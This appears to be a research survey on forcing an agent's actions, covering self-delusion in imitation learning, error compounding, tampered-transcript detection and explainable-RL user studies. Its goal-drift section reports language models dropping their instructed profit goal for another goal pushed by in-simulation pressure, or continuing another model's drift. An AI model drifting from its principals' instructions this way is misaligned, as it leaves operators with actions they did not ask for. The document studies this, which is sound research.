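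In the grid, the two effects are harder to separate, because forcing three moves to the left changes both the agent's cell and its transcript. A language model that then continues up the left-hand side may have worked out that this route is now shorter, or it may have inferred from its own moves that left was the right way to go. The forced moves caused its behaviour in both cases, but only the first shows that it can plan from a new position.

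### How a failure can strengthen the wrong belief

The results of an action don't always correct a mistaken belief, though they should. Ortega and colleagues simulated a player with five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model imitates this expert but isn't told which machine is best, so it starts with a probability of 0.2 for each.

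Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities that machine 3 is the best after the model has played it once.

| Result of playing machine 3 | Own action treated as evidence | Own action treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| It pays out | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| It does not pay out | 0.33 | 0.08 |

In the middle column, each loss on machine 3 raises the probability that it is the best machine, although a loss should lower that probability. An expert plays the best machine six times as often as any other, and a loss is a third as likely on the best machine as on the others. Each losing play of machine 3 therefore doubles its odds of being the best against any other machine (6 × 1/3 = 2).

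Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each method. When the model treated its own actions as evidence, it settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of these, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won only five times in the run. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it tried more machines and mostly played the best one by the end of all three runs. Three runs only illustrate the difference, but the calculation explains why the first method gets stuck.

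### Learning only from results

Ortega and colleagues propose that a model should learn from the results of its own actions and not from the actions themselves. Let θ be the fact that the expert knew, a the action and o its result. The two ways of updating are

- action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- action as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The second formula omits P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken the action.

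A language model does not apply either formula explicitly, so it has to learn the second one in training. Ortega and colleagues call their method *counterfactual teaching*:

1. The trainer sets up a task and tells an expert the hidden fact, but does not tell the model.
2. The model predicts the expert's action, samples its own action from that prediction, and carries it out. This action and its result go into the model's history.
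3. The expert reveals what it would have done at that point, and training makes the model more likely to predict this.

The model's own actions never depend on the hidden fact, so the model learns not to treat them as evidence about it. A model trained this way should also correctly handle actions forced by an uninformed experimenter. But if someone who knew more chose the first actions, the model would ignore the information in them.

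The method requires an expert who can respond to the model's own mistakes, so recorded demonstrations are not enough. If the model chooses a different action from the recorded one, the record does not show what would have happened next. Another record that begins with the model's action may come from a task with a different hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues described learning from records alone as an open problem.

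The mistake matters less when the agent can observe the hidden fact. If the doors were glass, the agent could see the prize, and its earlier choice would add no information about where the prize is.

### Errors that the model did not make

A forced action can also mislead a model about its own reliability. Suppose that 99 percent of writers are careful and get 1 percent of their sums wrong, while the other 1 percent are careless and get half of them wrong. A transcript with three errors in ten sums was written by a careless writer with probability 0.91. A model predicting the next line should therefore assign probability 0.46 to another error, up from 0.015 before it read the ten sums. If the model samples its answer from its predictions, it will make an error 46 percent of the time, even if the experimenter inserted all three errors.

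*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested for an effect of this kind by giving language models a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it changed the previous total by the right amount, so an early error did not automatically make later answers wrong.

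Accuracy fell as the task went on, either because the transcript grew longer or because it contained more of the model's own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, any decline since the first turn had to come from length. Accuracy fell further when a history of the same length contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also became less accurate as the error rate rose.

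By contrast, Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have taught the models to get the task right instead of continuing the transcript in the same style. The system also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reasoned afresh each time, and their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Errors in the history still reduced other models' accuracy, even when those models were asked to reason step by step.

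Removing older turns from the transcript also helped, because the next total depends only on the last total and the new number. This is the counterpart of resetting a recurrent agent's hidden state. An agent that needed an instruction from an earlier turn would lose it.

The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and estimated that earlier mistakes had contributed to later ones in roughly 48 percent of failures in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The estimates were 33 percent for a simulated shop and 20 percent for a set of general assistant tasks. There were no comparison runs without the first mistake, so this evidence cannot show that it caused the later ones. The agent may have kept failing because the task was too hard.

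### Taking over a run that has gone wrong

Models can also inherit a whole course of action. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximise profit. News and messages in the simulation pressed them to reduce emissions instead. The researchers measured *goal drift* at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profit-goal stocks − money in emissions-goal stocks) / total budget

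so that 0 means full adherence to the instructions and 1 means that all the money has gone to the other goal.

An older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted under this pressure. The newer models, all from 2025, barely drifted over 30 steps when they managed the portfolio from the start. The researchers then had each newer model take over for ten steps after a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted.

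| Model that took over | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B; Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | Continued the drift and usually added to it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Identified the correct goal but had trouble pursuing it |
| GPT-5-mini; GPT-5.1 | Consistently kept to the correct goal |

Results often varied considerably between runs of the same model, and every takeover continued the same GPT-4o-mini run. The takeovers are good evidence that a model can behave well from the start and badly after a takeover, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

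The transcript may not be the only cause, because the new model also inherited the portfolio. In a related experiment, where the instructions switched the goal partway through, several models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they already held. Unclear instructions can contribute to this failure to sell, as GPT-5-mini kept fully to the goal only when it was told explicitly that the budget included existing holdings. An experimenter could separate the effects of the transcript and the portfolio by giving the model the same portfolio with a transcript that shows no drift, such as one in which a client hands over the stocks. Any difference between this run and the original takeover would come from the transcript.

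Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited the original instructions to make the goal reducing emissions. The model's own earlier actions in the transcript now went against the only stated goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch to the new goal. Claude with reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched at once.

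Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning therefore continued another model's drift but abandoned its own earlier course. The two tests also differed in the direction of the change, the length of the history and how the wrong actions came about, so they don't show that the model relies less on its own history than on another model's.

### Whether a model notices that it did not write a turn

If a model detects that somebody has inserted an action, its later behaviour may be a response to the tampering. A forced run would then be poor evidence of how its behaviour depends on actions it chose itself.

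A standard transformer computes the same internal values for the same text, apart from rounding differences, whether it sampled a word itself or an experimenter inserted it. It can therefore detect an insertion only from the text, for example because a word was very unlikely given the words before it. If the experimenter samples the inserted text from the same model, with the same context and settings, no test based on the text can tell inserted words from the model's own better than chance.

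*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests detection by asking models directly. In one version, the prompt says that somebody may have tampered with the model's earlier turns and asks whether it wrote them all. The model must answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning. Another version asks the same question without mentioning an attack. The paper compares eight models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on altered and unaltered conversations. A model that always answers "me" scores 50 percent, even if few of the conversations were altered.

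*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that language models recognise and react to their own text after *post-training*, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Its detection prompt gives a 50 percent chance that researchers wrote the start of the model's answer. The model must then answer a question, look for signs such as an abrupt change of style, and judge whether researchers wrote the start.

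These prompts measure what a model can detect when asked. In a forced-action experiment, nobody warns the model, so it might miss an insertion that it could have found if asked. A model may also act differently after an unlikely turn and still answer "me" when asked who wrote it. The experimenter should therefore ask in a separate branch, after the same prefix, so that the question does not influence the behaviour under study. If behaviour changes just as much after prefixes that the model accepts as its own, detection is probably not the cause.

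The same issue arises outside the laboratory when a reviewer replaces an agent's proposed tool call, as in the randomised reviews by Sawarni and colleagues. The transcript then contains an action the agent did not choose.

### What one different action leads to

A forced action adds words to the transcript, and those words alone can make a model more likely to choose an action. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents*, gave models written instructions for ALFWorld tasks. They varied how often the instructions mentioned an object linked to a particular action, such as the microwave for "open microwave", while keeping the situation and the total word count the same.

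In a test with 185 saved situations, each extra mention raised the rate at which the model chose the linked action by about 0.9 percentage points, or about 7 points over eight mentions. When the model received the instructions as an image, the increase was about 0.3 points per mention. The mentions were in the instructions, not in the model's past actions, but a forced action could have a similar effect, so an agent that repeats a forced action may not have inferred anything from it. The experimenter can check this by mentioning the same objects in a neutral sentence, without forcing the action.

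Yang and colleagues also followed the consequences of a single action in the same 185 situations, which came from 64 successful runs. In each situation, one branch began with the action from the successful run (the reference action) and the other with a different action that was possible and relevant to the task (the competing action). The model, Qwen3.5-9B, then continued both branches greedily, with a limit of 40 steps.

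| Instructions | Mentions of the competing action's object | Success after the reference action | Success after the competing action | Extra steps after the competing action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0 | 30.3% | 28.1% | 2.5 |
| Text | 4 | 40.5% | 30.3% | 3.0 |
| Text | 8 | 34.1% | 26.5% | 1.4 |
| Image | 0 | 25.4% | 31.4% | 2.2 |
| Image | 4 | 41.1% | 31.4% | 3.4 |
| Image | 8 | 39.5% | 31.9% | 1.6 |

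The competing action lowered the success rate in five of the six comparisons. Only the two comparisons with four mentions were statistically significant (p = 0.025 and 0.030), and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. So the results are at best suggestive evidence that one competing action makes the model fail more often.

The effect on the number of steps is clearer. With text instructions, the competing branch needed 2.3 more steps on average (95 percent interval 1.6 to 3.2), which is close to the two steps that a wrong move adds in the grid if the agent has to undo it. This average covers only the 86 of 555 pairs in which both branches succeeded, so it leaves out every case in which the competing action led to failure.

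Both branches forced the first action, with no control branch where the model chose for itself. The results therefore compare two actions and do not show how either would change the model's usual performance. Even after the reference action, the model succeeded in at most 41 percent of cases, although it solved 66 percent of ALFWorld tasks when playing from the start with text instructions. The step limit may explain part of this gap, or the model may have had trouble continuing from a saved history. An unforced branch from the same saved points would help show which.

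### Forcing the answer instead of the opening

Some experiments let a model begin its reasoning freely and then force it to answer early. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method to find out when a model settles on an action. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid. Before each move, it received the whole grid as text but none of its earlier actions, though it could read its reasoning so far about that move.

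The researchers stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions, added a request for an immediate answer, and recorded the probability of each of the four moves. They counted the model's preference as settled from the point after which the most probable move no longer changed. On average, the probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preference typically settled about halfway through.

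In 753 of the decisions, Okcu and colleagues could also identify a sentence in which the model committed to its move. The preference had settled before that sentence in all but one of these decisions, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The model had settled on a move before first mentioning any candidate in only 37 percent of decisions. A sentence counted as a stated commitment only if it drew a conclusion and no later sentence mentioned a different move, which also makes the lead longer. An observer could not have known at the time that the preference was final, because even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preferred move still changed later in 8.9 percent of cases.

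This experiment forces the model's answer rather than its opening. The model wrote all the reasoning before each cut itself, and nothing followed the forced answer. The results therefore show when a preference forms, but not how later behaviour depends on earlier actions.

The same paper also reports a test closer to a forced prefix, in which the model was given reasoning from a different decision. In each of 396 such pairs, the prompt still contained the correct grid, but the other decision had ended in a different move. When forced to answer, the model assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the inserted reasoning, depending on the length of the excerpt, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had made in the actual situation. An explicit instruction to disregard the inserted reasoning changed the answer in only 5.8 percent of cases.

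The model could see the grid, so this case resembles the glass doors, where earlier actions should add nothing. The inserted text still had a strong influence, but the model had to answer at once. It might have noticed the mismatch if it could have kept reasoning.

Adding a single sentence could also change the answer. Okcu and colleagues added one saying that a recheck of the grid showed the second most likely move was correct. The model switched to that move in every case when its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 percent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the answer in 9.6 percent of cases, so the content of the added sentence mattered much more than the interruption.

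### Comparing prefixes by different authors

The experimenter, another model or the tested model itself can write the forced actions. Each choice makes a different comparison possible.

| Author of the prefix | Comparison | What it isolates | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | Histories in the same format with different error rates | The effect of the errors | Whether errors in the model's own style would have the same effect |
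| Another model | A run by that model that went well and one that went wrong | The effect of the wrong course, apart from the unfamiliar style | Whether the tested model would ever follow such a course |
| The tested model | Two different actions sampled from the same saved point | The effect of the choice, in the model's own style | The effect of actions that the model never takes |

Sinha and colleagues used the comparison in the first row. Their histories were artificial both with and without errors, so the difference between the two cannot come from someone else having written them. Menon and colleagues instead compared newer models that took over from another model with newer models that had managed the run from the start, so the author, the actions and the portfolio all changed together. Having the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini run without drift would show how much of the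 effect comes from continuing another model's work.

Prefixes sampled from the tested model are the least likely to be unusual for that model. Davinci-Tool samples alternative decisions this way after restoring a tool environment. If the transcript is the agent's only memory, the usual selection bias does not arise, and forcing such an action has the same effect as waiting for the model to choose it from the same saved point.

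This is true only if the forced turn contains everything that would have stayed in the transcript, including any reasoning. An experimenter who replaces only the action may leave reasoning that supports a different one. Sinha and colleagues had this problem when they inserted wrong answers after step-by-step reasoning, so they also generated reasoning to match the inserted answers. Errors in the history still reduced accuracy. If matching reasoning is hard to produce, the experimenter can remove the reasoning from both branches, although the model may then behave differently from usual.

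An experimenter can test whether a model treats an action differently because it appears to be its own by keeping the words and the state of the world the same and changing only who the action is attributed to. The forced actions appear as the model's own turns in one branch, while a user message in the other describes them as a previous agent's. If the model treats its past actions only as a record of what happened, it should continue in much the same way in both branches. If it repeats errors only when they appear as its own turns, it is probably using them as evidence about itself.

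## Using forced-action runs to explain an agent to people

Forced-action runs can also help someone who has watched an agent and wants to know why it did one thing and not another. The usual display shows a short control branch beside a forced one. Viewers see what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but they have to infer why it chose as it did.

People watching a forced-action run can easily misunderstand why the agent behaves as it does. In the grid without slips, the agent with the right-hand habit loses two steps after one forced move left. The delay comes only from the habit, but a viewer might conclude that the left-hand route is longer. The run helps the viewer predict this agent, but it is poor evidence about which route is better.

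Few researchers have built such displays. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with a counterfactual one.

### Contrasting expected consequences

In an early proposal, *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) call what the agent does the *fact* and the alternative the user has in mind the *foil*. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with traps, a forest and a monster, and a user asks why it goes up and then right instead of right and then up.

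Their method does not force the foil outright. It adds a bonus to the value of each action the user asked about:

Q_foil(s, a) = Q_learned(s, a) + Q_bonus(s, a)

The bonus shrinks with distance from the state where the question arose, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy. A model of the environment then simulates both policies, and classifiers turn the results into phrases such as "in the forest" or "in a trap". The explanation lists the consequences that only the agent's own policy would have.

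If the environment is random, the method can follow the most probable transition at every step, but this hides risks that build up. Suppose a route passes through five cells, and in each the agent has a 5 percent chance of slipping into a trap. The agent will fall into a trap about 23 percent of the time, yet the simulated run never shows a fall. The paper mentions building a Markov chain instead, which would show the probability of each outcome.

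In a pilot survey, 82 people chose between pairs of example explanations. They tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action, and more information to less. The survey did not test whether any explanation helped them understand the agent.

A contrast may not help people understand an agent. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked people to predict an agent's next move from a decision tree. Some trees described the whole policy, and others described only how it differed from a simple policy that participants had memorised. The complete trees generally worked better when they were the same size as the contrastive ones or smaller, and no worse when they were larger.

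### COViz

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, a display for an agent that drives a car on a simulated motorway. At each step of 200 drives, the program saves the state, forces the agent's second-best action once, and then lets the agent continue. Each alternative run lasts seven steps. In the resulting video, the real car is green, and a red rectangle moves away from it to show where the car would have gone.

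The program ranks the pairs of branches by

importance = |V(last state after own action) − V(last state after forced action)|

where V is the agent's own estimate of future reward. It shows the four highest-ranked pairs, leaving out any that overlap too much. Amitai and colleagues also tried ranking states by the difference in estimated value between actions at the fork. In the states this picked, the agent quickly returned to its original path, so the two branches looked almost the same.

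They combined the videos with bars that break down the reward the agent expects from each action. The agent earns reward for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and its network estimates each amount separately. Suppose the bars, in that order, are 2, 1 and 6 for moving right and 1, 4 and 2 for speeding up. The agent then moves right because the extra reward for keeping to the right-hand lane outweighs the lost reward for speed.

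Amitai and colleagues trained three agents with different reward weights and ran two studies. Participants watched four scenarios per agent and judged which of two kinds of reward had more weight for that agent. In the first study, each of 115 participants saw one type of display. In the second, 49 participants saw three types, always with the combined display last. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

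| Display | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving only | 0.31 | Not tested |
| Forced-action videos | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Videos and bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination did significantly better than any other display. The contribution of the forced-action videos is less clear. The paper does not report whether the difference between 0.31 and 0.42 is significant. It describes the videos and the bars as better than random guessing, but guessing would score 0.50 if each question had only two possible answers.

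The combined display also showed reward bars for both actions, whereas the bars-only display showed them only for the chosen action. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra bars. A group that saw bars for both actions but no forced-action video would have shown whether this was the case.

Participants' opinions did not reliably reflect what helped them. Those who saw only ordinary driving scored lowest but gave the highest average satisfaction rating. However, satisfaction did not differ significantly between groups. In the second study, 53 percent ranked the combination last, even though it led to the most correct answers.

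### Taking the agent somewhere unfamiliar

COViz forces a single action, so it mostly shows states near the agent's usual path. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) aims to show how an agent would behave in unfamiliar states. Its method pauses the agent at a random point, lets a separate exploration policy steer it for a fixed number of steps, and then returns control to the agent. Because the exploration policy uses only legal moves, every state where the agent resumes control is reachable.

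The experiment used a grid with four rooms and an agent trained from a start in one room. Participants watched ten videos and then answered ten questions about runs that began elsewhere. One group saw randomly chosen ordinary runs, another saw runs containing states where the agent was most certain of its action, and a third saw runs after exploration.

| Videos | Picked the agent's real continuation from three | Predicted success or failure correctly |
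|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary runs | 4% | 63% |
| Runs with the most certain choices | 15% | 64% |
| Runs after exploration | 36% | 69% |

Guessing would score 33 percent in the middle column, so the exploration videos mainly stopped people from being misled. The agent usually failed from the new room, but one of the wrong answers showed a policy that always succeeded. People who had seen only successful runs probably chose that answer. Each group in this test had ten participants. The differences in the last column were not significant.

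Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed the policy was deterministic, or that an agent doing well in one situation would do well everywhere. They also hand-coded the exploration policy to reach all parts of the grid evenly, which would be much harder in a complex environment.

### Showing when the agent would choose differently

A user may instead want to know what would have to change for the agent to choose another action. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search for a short sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the agent would make the desired choice. They score each sequence A by

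L = αR + βF + γS

where a lower score is better. R is the length of the sequence, F is one minus the probability that the agent would take those actions itself, and S is one minus the probability that the agent makes the desired choice at the end. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each term.

RACCER uses a measure called S to account for chance. In the test game, an agent tries to shoot a dragon, and trees that block its shot can regrow at random. RACCER runs each action sequence ten times and counts how often the agent ends up making the desired choice.

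Ten runs are too few to rank many candidate sequences reliably. A sequence that works 70 percent of the time has a 2.8 percent chance of succeeding in all ten runs. Among 100 such sequences, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one will do so. The experimenter can correct for this by retesting the winning sequence with new random numbers.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with a method that uses a neural network to generate the alternative state directly. Of 121 participants, those who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's actions correctly 76.2 percent of the time, against 70.9 percent for those who saw the other method's. They were no better at telling which of two agents gave more weight to cost and which to speed (53.2 against 58.6 percent). Every group saw explanations, so the study does not show how much either method helped. It also cannot show whether accounting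 for chance made the difference, because the methods differed in other ways, such as whether their states were possible under the game's rules.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, also show people a state in which the agent would have chosen differently, but they generate it with a learned model that works backwards from the desired result. Their participants watched a robot fail to make coffee after someone had moved, removed or blocked an object. Participants identified the cause in 64.9 percent of cases if they also saw pictures of the surroundings the robot needed, and in 26.5 percent if they did not. Guessing would give about 6 percent.

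This is a large effect, but the pictures made the task partly one of spotting the difference between two scenes. The researchers had also trained the agents in one unchanging layout so that they would fail when something moved. The result is good evidence that such pictures help people find what went wrong, but weaker evidence that they help people predict an agent's behaviour in general.

### Looking for better actions after a bad run

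Displays can also show how a run could have gone better. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches for small changes to the actions that led to a failure. In its illustration, a plant dies during sunny weather. The program first checks whether more water would have saved the plant in the same weather (a single-episode counterfactual). It then repeats the new actions in many kinds of simulated weather to estimate how often they would work. A user who sees only the first result may learn a remedy that depends on the weather staying the same.

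ACTER also offers several different remedies. For example, a driver could avoid a crash by slowing down or by changing lanes, and showing only one of these might suggest that it was the only option.

Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, extend this search to actions that can take any value in a range, such as insulin doses. They measure how far the new actions a′ depart from the original actions a by

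D = Σ |a − a′| / (|a| + δ)

where δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. They then train a new policy to earn a high reward while keeping D small. The new policy controls the whole segment, so the result shows what better actions would have achieved, not how the original agent would have continued after a forced change.

The tests used simulated patients with diabetes and Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. Each segment lasted 20 steps, which is one hour for the patients. In one example hour, slightly different insulin doses raised the total reward from 12.8 to 13.7. The method can also keep some actions fixed, for instance by requiring a set dose whenever glucose is low.

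For each test segment, the method generated ten new runs and succeeded if at least one earned more reward than the original. It succeeded in 81 percent of Lunar Lander segments under one setting and 82 percent across three levels of gravity. But rerunning the original policy, without searching for better actions, succeeded in 61 and 50 percent, respectively.

This measure is especially weak in a random environment. If the policy is unchanged, the runs are independent and ties are impossible, at least one of ten reruns will beat the original 91 percent of the time by luck alone. The Lunar Lander baseline probably stayed lower because the researchers ran it in evaluation mode, which normally removes the policy's own randomness. Comparing average rewards over many runs would show whether the new actions are better. Dong and colleagues did not test whether their explanations help people.

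### One branch and the most striking pairs

A single pair of branches can also mislead people. On the slippery floor, the agent with the right-hand habit slips independently in the two branches, and in about 19 percent of pairs it finishes no later after being forced to move left once than it does without the forced move. Someone who saw only one of those pairs would think the forced move did no harm.

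Shared noise would make most pairs more representative. The experimenter can also show several branches from the same point, or state how often each outcome occurred. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) instead subtracts the future states the agent expects after its second-best action from those it expects after its best one. None of the user studies described here tested whether seeing several branches rather than one helps people judge an agent.

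Choosing the most striking pairs creates a different problem, because viewers who see only those pairs may think the agent's choices matter much more than they do. Suppose forcing an action has no average effect, and the difference between the two branches' final values comes from luck alone, with a standard deviation of 1. The four largest differences among 1,000 independent pairs would still average about 3.1.

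Amitai and colleagues partly tested the effect of selection by repeating their study with states that the agent encountered often. In the less informative of these states, participants did worse than a coin toss with every display except the combination of videos and bars. The selected pairs therefore made the agents' preferences easier to see than they would be in much of ordinary driving. To give viewers a fair picture, the experimenter could rank states by the average difference over many continuations, show new runs from the chosen states, and say how common such states are.

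### Reading a preference into a consequence

A car that moves into the right-hand lane may be trying to reach that lane or to collect a reward for changing lanes. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, measured how often people misidentify an agent's goal. They trained agents in the game Ms. Pacman to eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life quickly. Their 100 participants then tried to identify each agent's goal from four types of explanation, none of which involved forced actions.

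| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Chart and description of the rewards it expects | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Picture highlighting what influenced its next action | 22.5% |

Random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. Even with the video, participants mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that eats energy pills and ghosts slightly more often than they identified it correctly. The two strategies overlap, so participants may have confused something the agent did along the way with its goal.

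Participants may also have answered based on what they expected a sensible agent to do. When they read only a description of the next action, they chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although each was correct 100 times. Participants were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

The reward bars in the COViz studies are one remedy, because they show directly which reward the agent expects. In the first study, combining the bars with COViz helped most with an agent whose two strongest preferences, changing lanes and keeping to the right, tend to go together. An experimenter can also choose situations where the two preferences lead to different actions. If the car is in the right-hand lane, an agent that values keeping to the right should stay there, and one that values changing lanes should leave.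 Forcing the car into that lane and handing back control would show whether the agent stays.
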